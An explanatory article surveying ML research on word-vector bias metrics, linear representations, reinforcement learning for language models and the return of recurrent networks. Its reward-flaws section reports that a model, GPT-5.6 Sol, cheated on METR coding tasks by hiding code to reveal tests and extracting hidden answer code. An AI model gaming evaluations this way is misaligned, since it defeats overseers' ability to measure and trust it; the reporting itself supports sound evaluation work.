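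Problems with WEAT had already appeared with the simpler vectors. Caliskan and colleagues had designed it to detect associations, but others began using it to predict whether a system would treat people unfairly. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such predictions held for static vectors from word2vec and the related program fastText. The researchers made the vectors more or less biased, built language systems on them, and checked whether unfairness in the systems rose and fell with the WEAT score.

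One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may decide that "she" is the nurse. On this task, WEAT correlated moderately with unfairness for word2vec and not at all for fastText. The other task was detecting hate speech. In English, the WEAT score correlated with the gap in how much hate speech the system caught, positively when the researchers altered the finished vectors and negatively when they altered the training text. In Spanish, they found no reliable positive correlation. They argued that more complicated models were unlikely to do better.

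One objection is that the WEAT word lists did not match the bias in each task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the tasks. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was 0, the pronoun system's performance (on a 0-to-1 scale) differed by about 0.1 between sentences that fit stereotypes and those that did not. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a different bias score that had correlated strongly with unfairness in applications. The correlation disappeared when the researchers measured the score on a dataset other than the one used for the application.

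WEAT is *refuted* as a general predictor of unfair behaviour, although it can work when the test words closely match the task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider it a good way to study prejudice in human writing, which is closer to how Caliskan and colleagues used it.

### Why word vectors form parallelograms

The analogy test was flawed, but the vectors had some linear structure that needed explaining. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec in effect compresses a table of how often words occur together. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a table produces analogies. They assume that every word is a combination of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is royal or whether it is male, and that each attribute independently affects which other words it occurs with.

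For example, suppose two words occur together 1.5 times as often if they match on royalty and 0.5 times as often if they don't, and that the factors for gender are 1.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the factors gives each pair's frequency relative to chance:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| queen | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| man | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
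| woman | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Dividing the "king" row by the "queen" row gives 1.5, 0.67, 1.5 and 0.67, and dividing "man" by "woman" gives the same four numbers. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences, so "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman" exactly. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" therefore gives "queen", even when no words are excluded. Without logarithms the differences are unequal, which explains why vectors built from the raw table do worse.

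The theory also explains why analogies still work without data on how often the paired words appear together. Korchinski and colleagues set the Wikipedia co-occurrence counts for pairs like "king" and "queen" to zero, and accuracy hardly fell. The offset between two words comes mostly from how they relate to the whole vocabulary, and very little from how often they appear together.

Dhruva Karkada and colleagues had studied the training process earlier in 2025. They found that the strongest patterns in the table already separate aspects of meaning, and that analogies improve at first as the vectors include more of these patterns. Real words fit the theory only roughly, because many have several senses and some attributes belong to hierarchies, which the model of independent attributes leaves out.

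### Concepts as directions in language models

Few people now build systems on static vectors, but the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction has become more popular. Researchers call it the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

Kiho Park and colleagues gave it a precise form in 2023. A language model's last step compares its internal vector h for the text so far with an output vector u for each possible next word. The difference between two words' output vectors determines their relative odds:

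```
log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))
```

Adding a vector v to h therefore raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by v · (u(queen) − u(king)). If that product is 2, the odds rise about 7.4-fold. For v to represent gender, it must also raise the odds of "actress" over "actor" by a similar amount, without affecting unrelated concepts such as the language of the text. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, Park and colleagues found such directions for gender, for translation from English to French and for the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts.

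They also reported that the directions of independent concepts are perpendicular, under a suitable definition of angle. This is weaker evidence, because random vectors with thousands of numbers are nearly perpendicular too, as others later pointed out.

Jack Merullo and colleagues found that language models sometimes use arithmetic much like word2vec's. In tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, a middle layer of the model adds roughly the same vector whatever the word is. The models did this when recalling something from training, but not when copying an answer from the prompt.

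Lee and colleagues collect much of the evidence on both sides. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe was only 62% to 75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at telling whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Strengthening one direction in the internal vectors of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge. In a 2025 study of six traits, including truthfulness and flattery, directions at the 15th of a model's 28 layers worked best for both detecting and changing the traits.

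However, Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which fits the way Sunday leads back to Monday. Other researchers have found spirals for the numbers in addition problems, and a recurrent network that uses the size of a vector to store a token's position. Some relations have no simple linear form. In another 2025 study, Merullo and colleagues used a single linear formula to try to predict the vector for a fact's answer from the vector for its subject. This worked for countries and their capitals, which often appear together in the training text, but failed for companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often. The models can also name the chief executives, so the failure isn't just due to missing knowledge.

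Whether the circle is a counterexample depends on how the linear representation hypothesis is defined. No single direction can capture the days' cyclic order, but a linear probe with a separate score for each day can identify each day on the circle, because each lies farthest out in its own direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strongest version, that all features are linear directions, "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. The weakest version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

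The idea therefore holds only under certain conditions. One seems to be how often things occur together in the training text, though the evidence so far is a correlation. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers state the model, layer, feature and test data for every claim, and whether the model merely contains the information or also uses it. A probe can show only that the information is there. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the vector and check that the output changes as predicted. Many interpretability tools assume linear directions without testing for them in the layer being studied. Park and colleagues' mathematical theory covers only a model's final layer, but researchers usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

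## Which lessons from game and robot-control reinforcement learning hold for language models?

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text, and developers then train them further with reinforcement learning. Researchers had developed its methods in the 2010s, mostly on Atari games and simulated robots. Some of these methods turned out to be unnecessary for language models, but as training changed again, developers went back to a few they had dropped.

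### Policies, rewards and advantages

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from the results of its own actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a network that gives each possible action a probability. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, such as points in a game, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

A value estimate is the total reward the agent can expect, on average, from its current situation. The advantage of an action is how much better things turn out than this estimate. If a player is expected to score 50 more points, makes a move and goes on to score 60, the estimated advantage of the move is 10. The simplest method, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and updates each weight as follows:

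```
new w = w + η × advantage × (slope of log p at w)
```

Here p is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The update makes that action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an agent always scores between 50 and 60. If the formula used the raw score, every action would become more likely whenever the agent tried it, and the agent would be slow to learn which actions are better. Subtracting the value estimate removes most of this noise.

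### What games and simulated robots taught

DeepMind's deep Q-network of 2015 learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the program stored its experience in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it. The training targets also depended on the network's own estimates, so they would have shifted with every update. DeepMind therefore calculated them with an older copy of the network, called a target network, which it refreshed only occasionally.

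For simulated robots, researchers often trained the policy directly, with a second network to estimate values. One oversized update could ruin the policy, and the agent would then collect its next data with the ruined policy. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) limited how far each update could change the policy's probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017) replaced this limit with a simpler one, called clipping:

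```
ratio = p under the new policy / p under the old policy
objective = the smaller of  ratio × advantage
                       and  clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage
```

Suppose an action starts with a probability of 0.10 and has an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 0.12 brings the objective to 2.4. Above 0.12 the objective stays at 2.4, so it gives no incentive to raise the probability further.

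In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed how unreliable results with such methods could be. They used TRPO to train a simulated cheetah to run, repeated the training ten times with only the random seed changed, and averaged the results in two groups of five. The two average learning curves differed enough to look like they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the papers Henderson's team had reviewed used more than five seeds. Three public implementations of TRPO, run with the same settings, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the cheetah task. Switching PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 cut its score on a hopping task from 2,790 to 61, though the larger network might have done better with other settings.

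In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine additions in PPO's standard code that the PPO paper left out or barely mentioned, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. They tested PPO and TRPO with and without these additions, training at least 80 agents for each score in the table.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
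|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with tuned additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions helped both methods on every task, and with them the older TRPO beat PPO by 28% on Humanoid. Researchers had credited clipping for PPO's lead over TRPO, so this finding is largely *re-explained*. Clipping also did not keep the ratios within its limits. Each round of updates starts at a ratio of 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same slope, so a large step can overshoot the limits.

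Clipping may still have been useful, since PPO without it did clearly worse on Walker2d. The versions without clipping also used policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than standard PPO's, which may have kept their updates small even without clipping.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), Google researchers trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks while varying over 50 design choices. PPO's objective did better than five alternatives on four of the tasks. The plain policy gradient did worse, probably because training reused each batch of data for several updates, and after the first update the data came from an outdated policy. Using smaller starting weights in the policy's last layer, a detail that papers rarely mentioned, raised the score on the Humanoid task by 66%. Clipping the value estimates, as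 PPO's standard code does, lowered performance.

### How language models differ

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. A simulated robot's policy starts with random weights, so the robot moves erratically at first, but a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it gives nearly all the probability to a few sensible tokens at each step.

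The outcome of an action is also easier to predict. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that uncertainty in older settings often came from the environment, while a chosen token is simply added to the text. The model usually gets one reward for the whole answer, after finishing it. Developers can also have it answer the same prompt many times and compare the results.

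Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that most of PPO is unnecessary under these conditions. PPO can require four large networks in memory at once: the model being trained, an unchanged copy for comparison, a reward model that imitates human preferences, and a value network.

PPO has a setting λ, between 0 and 1, that controls how much it relies on the value network's estimates. A low λ reduces random variation but lets errors in the estimates affect training, while λ = 1 uses the rewards the agent actually received. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommended 0.9 for robots. In tests on a language model with 7 billion parameters, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ was lowered. PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off slightly improved the results.

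The next table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged better than a reference answer. Pythia and Llama are the language models the researchers trained.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient, each token an action | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, whole answer one action | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
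| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. It needs no value network, but generating several answers per prompt takes extra computation.

The large gap in the last column may mostly reflect one bad PPO run rather than a weakness in PPO itself. The Llama model trained with PPO gave answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 with RLOO, which suggests that the PPO settings suited the task poorly. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check GPT-4's preferences against people's. Still, the simpler methods did at least as well as PPO in all three settings, so the value network was evidently not essential in them.

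### Comparing answers within a group

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also uses other answers to the same prompt in place of a value network. Each answer's advantage is

```
advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely.

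RLOO would give 0.86 and −0.29 for the same group, so the two methods differ here only in scale. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Replay buffers and target networks, which solved a real problem in Atari games, are mostly unnecessary for language models trained this way. The model keeps producing new answers, so it doesn't need a large buffer of old experience. There is also no value network, so there are no shifting value targets to stabilize.

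### Value networks and clipping come back

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, even if only one step was wrong. A value network could in principle show where the expected reward fell. This difference matters more for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens than for the short summaries and replies that Ahmadian and colleagues studied.

Value networks also had problems with long answers. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, explains that developers usually initialized them from a reward model, which biased the early estimates. When λ is below 1, the final reward also has less influence on earlier tokens. At λ = 0.95, its weight 100 tokens before the end is only about 0.6%. Researchers responded by pretraining the value network and adjusting λ to the length of the answer.

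*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined seven such techniques with PPO. In the developers' own comparison, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained this way did better on the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition than models trained with GRPO or DAPO, a 2025 refinement of GRPO. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, questions whether a value network can stay accurate over long chains of reasoning or reliably credit the right steps. Whether language models need value networks is therefore still disputed, and the answer may depend on how long their outputs are.

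Clipping came back in altered forms. The usual upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is 1.2, so a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before clipping takes effect, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This makes it hard for rare tokens to become common, and the model's answers can become too uniform. DAPO raised the upper limit to 1.28 and kept the lower limit unchanged.

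### Which tricks matter?

By 2025, published advice on nearly every part of GRPO was contradictory. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the main tricks one at a time in the same code. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in both base (pretrained only) and further tuned versions. They trained the models on three sets of 5,000 mathematics problems (easy, medium and hard) and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks.

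One trick is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, because dividing made the updates too large on problems the model nearly always gets right. If only one answer in eight is wrong, for example, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by it triples the advantages.

Another trick, used in DAPO, is to give all tokens equal weight. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so each token of a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token answer. DAPO also excludes answers that were cut off at the length limit, which GRPO would count as wrong. The table summarises when each trick helped.

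| Trick | Helped | Did not help, or helped little |
|---|---|---|
| No division by standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems |
| Higher clipping limit | Tuned models | Base models |
| Equal weight for all tokens | Base models | Tuned models |
| Ignoring cut-off answers | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens |

Most of the contradictory findings thus depended on the model and data each side had used. The higher clipping limit helped tuned models explore. At the old limit, clipping had mostly affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in an argument. Liu and colleagues also reported that adding two tricks to PPO's objective, without a value network, worked better than either GRPO or DAPO. One trick gives all tokens equal weight, and the other subtracts the mean of the group but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

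These recommendations may not apply to other models. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning improved Qwen models a great deal and Llama models only slightly. The tuned Qwen3 models gained only about 2% in the baseline tests, which makes differences between tricks hard to measure. The shaded bands in Liu and colleagues' graphs show fluctuations along a training curve, so they can't replace the repeated runs that Henderson and colleagues called for.

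Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, asked which choices still matter with much more computation. They spent over 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured its pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. They described each method with a curve:

```
pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)
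```

C is the computation spent, M is the computation needed to make half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two methods start at 0.20 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and an M of 500 hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.60 and an M of 2,000 hours. The first leads 0.44 to 0.40 after 2,000 hours, but by 10,000 hours the second is ahead, 0.53 to 0.49. Someone who stopped at 2,000 hours would pick the wrong method, just as small experiments could not show how well transformers would scale compared with LSTMs.

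Khatri and colleagues found that most of the disputed tricks mainly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling. Three ways of normalising the advantages performed about equally, which fits Liu and colleagues' result for hard problems. The form of clipping mattered more, and two newer methods, GSPO and CISPO, had much higher ceilings than DAPO. GSPO calculates a single ratio for the whole answer. CISPO caps the ratio but keeps every token's contribution to the update, while ordinary clipping removes some tokens' contributions.

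The age of the data may explain why limits on the ratio mattered for Khatri and colleagues but not for Ahmadian and colleagues. To avoid leaving processors idle, Khatri's team let the model write new answers while training continued, so the policy could be up to eight updates ahead of its data. Outdated data had also been a problem for the plain policy gradient on simulated robots. The finding that language models don't need clipping therefore probably holds only when the data is fresh.

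The software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, one of the largest gains. Engstrom and colleagues' warning about code details therefore also applies to language models.

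Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, fitted its curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run, and correctly predicted how the model would do at 100,000 hours. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, a much larger model in the same study overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. A single run in the later experiments took 16,000 hours, so few groups could repeat each one with many random seeds.

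### Exploiting flaws in the reward

The lesson from games that has carried over best is that agents exploit flaws in the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

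DeepMind (2020) explains the circling in CoastRunners as a problem with reward shaping, which means giving rewards for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards are safe if each position has a fixed number of points and every move earns the new position's points minus the old one's, because a full circle then earns exactly 0. The targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap, so circling became the best policy.

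Rewards for language models have flaws too. Ahmadian and colleagues consider it crucial to penalize a model for drifting too far from the original, because a model trained to score well on a reward model without this penalty starts to write less coherently. Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out when they trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. But rewards based on checkable answers can also reinforce the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues removed many true-or-false questions from their training data because models were getting them right through faulty reasoning.

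A recent example comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long the task takes a person) that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks. In its report on the model, METR (2026) describes the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

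| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also warned that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

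OpenAI trained the boat agent on the score it exploited, while METR observed a finished model during a test and did not trace the behaviour back to its training. Training on tasks with automatic checks could well encourage such behaviour, but METR's results do not establish this. The boat agent also broke no rule, because it was given only a score to maximise, whereas the tasks disallowed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's strategies. In both cases, though, the system could earn a score without doing the job. This problem does not depend on any particular architecture, so it may outlast many other findings about today's models.

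## Which ideas were written off and then came back?

Recurrent networks were out of favour for language models for longer than value networks and clipping, which came back quickly. By about 2020 hardly anyone used recurrent networks for large language models, but since 2024 several developers have released large models in which most of the layers that carry information between words are recurrent. Unlike an LSTM, these layers can process all the words of a training text at once.

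### The parallel scan

An LSTM has to process a text one word at a time because its gates and new content depend partly on its previous output.

Suppose instead that the update is

```
h[t] = a[t]×h[t−1] + b[t]
```

and that a[t] and b[t] depend only on the current word. All the values of a and b are then available from the start. Two updates in a row also amount to a single update of the same form:

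```
a2×(a1×h + b1) + b2 = (a2×a1)×h + (a2×b1 + b2)
```

A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps before it knows the state they start from. The parallel scan, an algorithm from the 1980s, does this in rounds. In the first round it merges each step with the one before it, and in the second it merges each result with the one two places back. Here is a scan of four steps, with each cell giving a and then b:

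| Step | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 8 | 0.5, 8 | 0.5, 8 |
| 2 | 0.5, 2 | 0.25, 6 | 0.25, 6 |
| 3 | 0.5, 4 | 0.25, 5 | 0.125, 7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 1 | 0.1, 1.8 | 0.025, 2.4 |

If the state starts at 0, the four states are 8, 6, 7 and 2.4, the second numbers in the last column. Going one step at a time gives the same answer. For example, the last state is 0.2 × 7 + 1 = 2.4. All the merges within a round can happen at once. Four steps need two rounds, 1,024 steps need ten, and doubling the length adds one more round.

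The scan doesn't work if the update passes the state through a curve such as tanh, because two such updates can't be combined into one of the same form. Newer recurrent layers therefore use a linear update. They include state-space models, which borrow their equations from control engineering and of which Mamba (2023) is the best known. Linear attention replaces the exponential in the attention formula so that the layer can keep a running total instead of a list of earlier tokens. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a linear attention layer is a recurrent network.

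### A smaller LSTM

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, removed just enough from the LSTM and the GRU to make a scan possible, and then simplified them further. They calculated the gates and the new content from the current input alone. They also dropped the tanh functions and the LSTM's output gate, which left no need for a separate memory cell. The minimal GRU is

```
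z[t] = σ(U·x[t])
h[t] = (1 − z[t])×h[t−1] + z[t]×(V·x[t])
```

where U and V hold the weights. This is the linear update above, with a = 1 − z and b = z × (V·x).

On sequences of 512 tokens, a training step was 175 times as fast for the minimal GRU as for the ordinary one, and 235 times as fast for the minimal LSTM. At 4,096 tokens, both minimal versions were over 1,300 times as fast. The researchers wrote all four networks in plain PyTorch, so someone switching from PyTorch's own heavily optimised LSTM would gain less. The minimal versions used about 88% more memory.

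The simplification made the networks worse at tracking a state that keeps changing. In one test, a network reads a series of moves around a circle and has to give the final position. On sequences longer than those in training, the LSTM scored a perfect 1.0 and the minimal LSTM 0.79. A gate in the first minimal layer depends only on the latest input, while an LSTM gate can also depend on what the network has stored from earlier steps. Extra layers partly make up for this, because the second layer's input already depends on earlier steps. On a task that requires copying only the relevant tokens, the minimal LSTM's accuracy rose from 38% with one layer to 96% with three.

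Two minimal networks and a transformer all reached a test loss of 1.55 on about a million characters of Shakespeare. That dataset is tiny by current standards, and Feng and colleagues had only older processors with 16 gigabytes of memory. The LSTM had also looked competitive at small scale before, so the result could not show whether minimal recurrent networks would keep up with transformers as both grew.

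### Scanning a network that isn't linear

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, found a way to use the scan without making the update linear. They treat all the states of a sequence as unknowns in one set of equations and solve it by Newton's method, which guesses every state, replaces the update with a linear approximation at each guess, solves the resulting linear problem and repeats. The linear problem has the form h[t] = a[t]×h[t−1] + b[t], so a parallel scan can solve it.

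For the update h[t] = h[t−1]²/4 + 1, started from 0, the method's initial guess for every state is 1, the value that state would have if the one before it were 0.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one round of Newton's method | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3750 | 1.4375 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3906 | 1.4834 |
| Exact answer | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3906 | 1.4835 |

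The method was up to 665 times as fast as processing the sequence step by step. Three rounds were always enough for the versions of the LSTM and GRU tested, but other designs might need more, and with too many rounds the method would lose that advantage.

Each scan still has to multiply together the slopes of successive updates. In an ordinary LSTM every number in the state affects every other, so these slopes form large matrices, and doubling the size of the state makes each multiplication about eight times as expensive. The Apple researchers therefore let each number in the state depend only on its own past. (In the LSTM version, it also depends on the matching memory cell.) They called the simplified cells ParaLSTM and ParaGRU, and built them into a modern network with normalisation, short convolutions and the dense layers of a transformer. They then compared perplexity, where lower is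 better, at four sizes:

| Parameters | Transformer | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

The recurrent networks did worse than the transformer at small sizes but better at large ones. Gundlach and colleagues had found the opposite with an older LSTM, which fell further behind as models grew. Some of the LSTM's poor scaling may therefore have come from the network around the cell, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The transformer may also have been under-tuned, since each model was tried with only three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. The four largest models were too weak to compare on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where all scored between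 23% and 27%, about what guessing would give.

Danieli and colleagues also trained single layers on artificial tasks. The table gives the best accuracy of three runs, in percent.

| Task | LSTM | ParaLSTM | Mamba2 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 100 | 100 | 52 | 53 |
| Position after moves on a circle | 100 | 95 | 57 | 100 |
| Result of successive shuffles of five objects | 100 | 38 | 36 | 28 |
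| Copying out a sequence | 100 | 67 | 55 | 100 |

(The transformer's perfect score on the circle task is for sequences as long as those in training. In the comparison that Feng and colleagues used, which tested longer sequences, a transformer scored 0.04.)

ParaLSTM recovered much of the ability lost with linear recurrence, but it still could not follow shuffles, which requires the numbers in the state to mix. In its summary of the research, Apple claims that the trade-off between nonlinearity and training speed was "just a consequence of computational limitations". The shuffling result suggests that some of those limitations remain. A full LSTM solved the task, but the method is still too computationally demanding for a full LSTM of useful size. At 7 billion parameters, a training step also took 18% longer for ParaGRU than for the transformer, and 38% longer for ParaLSTM.

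### How much of the LSTM craft returned?

Some of the old advice applies to the new networks. Feng and colleagues found that a higher forget-gate bias made the minimal LSTM learn faster and more steadily, and they clipped gradients in some of their experiments. But Danieli and colleagues trained ParaLSTM successfully with all biases starting at 0. They capped the size of the recurrent weights to keep the state from growing out of control over long sequences, a concern similar to the one behind gradient clipping in 2012. ParaLSTM also ties the input and forget gates together, a simplification that Greff and colleagues had found harmless in 2015.

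Other old practices have not come back. Danieli and colleagues trained on 2,048 tokens at a time and sent gradients through all of them, so they didn't need to cut text into 35-word pieces. Nobody has had a reason to go back to reversing source sentences either. A finding that no longer applies can become useful again when people return to the kind of system it describes, but it has to be retested on the new version.

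### Mixing recurrence with attention

Most large models with recurrent layers also keep some attention layers, because a recurrent layer has to compress all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, whereas full attention can look up any of them exactly. If each token's vector in a layer has 128 numbers, a recurrent layer using linear attention has a state of 128² + 128 = 16,512 numbers, however long the text is. Full attention stores two vectors, or 256 numbers, for every token, so it needs more memory than the recurrent state after 65 tokens and about 1,550 times as much after 100,000. According to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), purely linear models may lose some of the ability to retrieve information, and replacing the wrong attention layers can hurt performance.

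Google DeepMind's Griffin and AI21 Labs' Jamba, both from 2024, were early hybrids. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers did better than either pure design. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that hybrids often match or beat full-attention models, and gives 2025 models from Nvidia and from Moonshot AI's Kimi team as examples. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that hybrids can express more, and learn more efficiently as they grow, than either pure design.

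In January 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid model with 456 billion parameters and one full-attention layer after every seven linear-attention layers. That October, it went back to full attention with its M2 model. Its engineers explained that the hybrid's weakness in multi-step reasoning had become clear only at larger scale, and that the software for linear attention was less mature.

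Recurrence has returned to large models, mostly as a more efficient complement to attention and rarely as its replacement. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 model releases up to September 2026 and found growing use of hybrids. They also compared 11 of the strongest open models and found that explicit lookup of individual tokens remains important. They chose the models by hand and do not claim that a particular kind of attention made any of them better.

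### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the chips and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. A good idea that doesn't suit the available hardware and software can look like a failure. The LSTM fits this description fairly well, because it made poor use of graphics processors, unlike the transformer.

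But recurrence did not need new chips to return. The scan already existed, and by 2018 Eric Martin and Chris Cundy had used it to train linear recurrent networks. The minimal GRU is their design without one of its functions. Recurrence still lacked fast code and enough people interested in writing it. Hooker counts software as part of the lottery, so this can still fit her account. However, the LSTM's poor use of distant context was a weakness of its design, whatever chip it ran on.

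Hooker's main example is neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. For example, such a network cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose it answers yes when w1×x1 + w2×x2 is greater than a threshold T. It must answer no when both inputs are off, so T must be at least 0. It must answer yes when only one is on, so w1 and w2 must each be greater than T. But then their sum is also greater than T, so the network wrongly answers yes when both are on.

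A second layer solves the problem, but researchers had no widely accepted way to train one until backpropagation became popular in 1986. Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s, when many researchers preferred support vector machines, which have a convex loss and had stronger theoretical guarantees.

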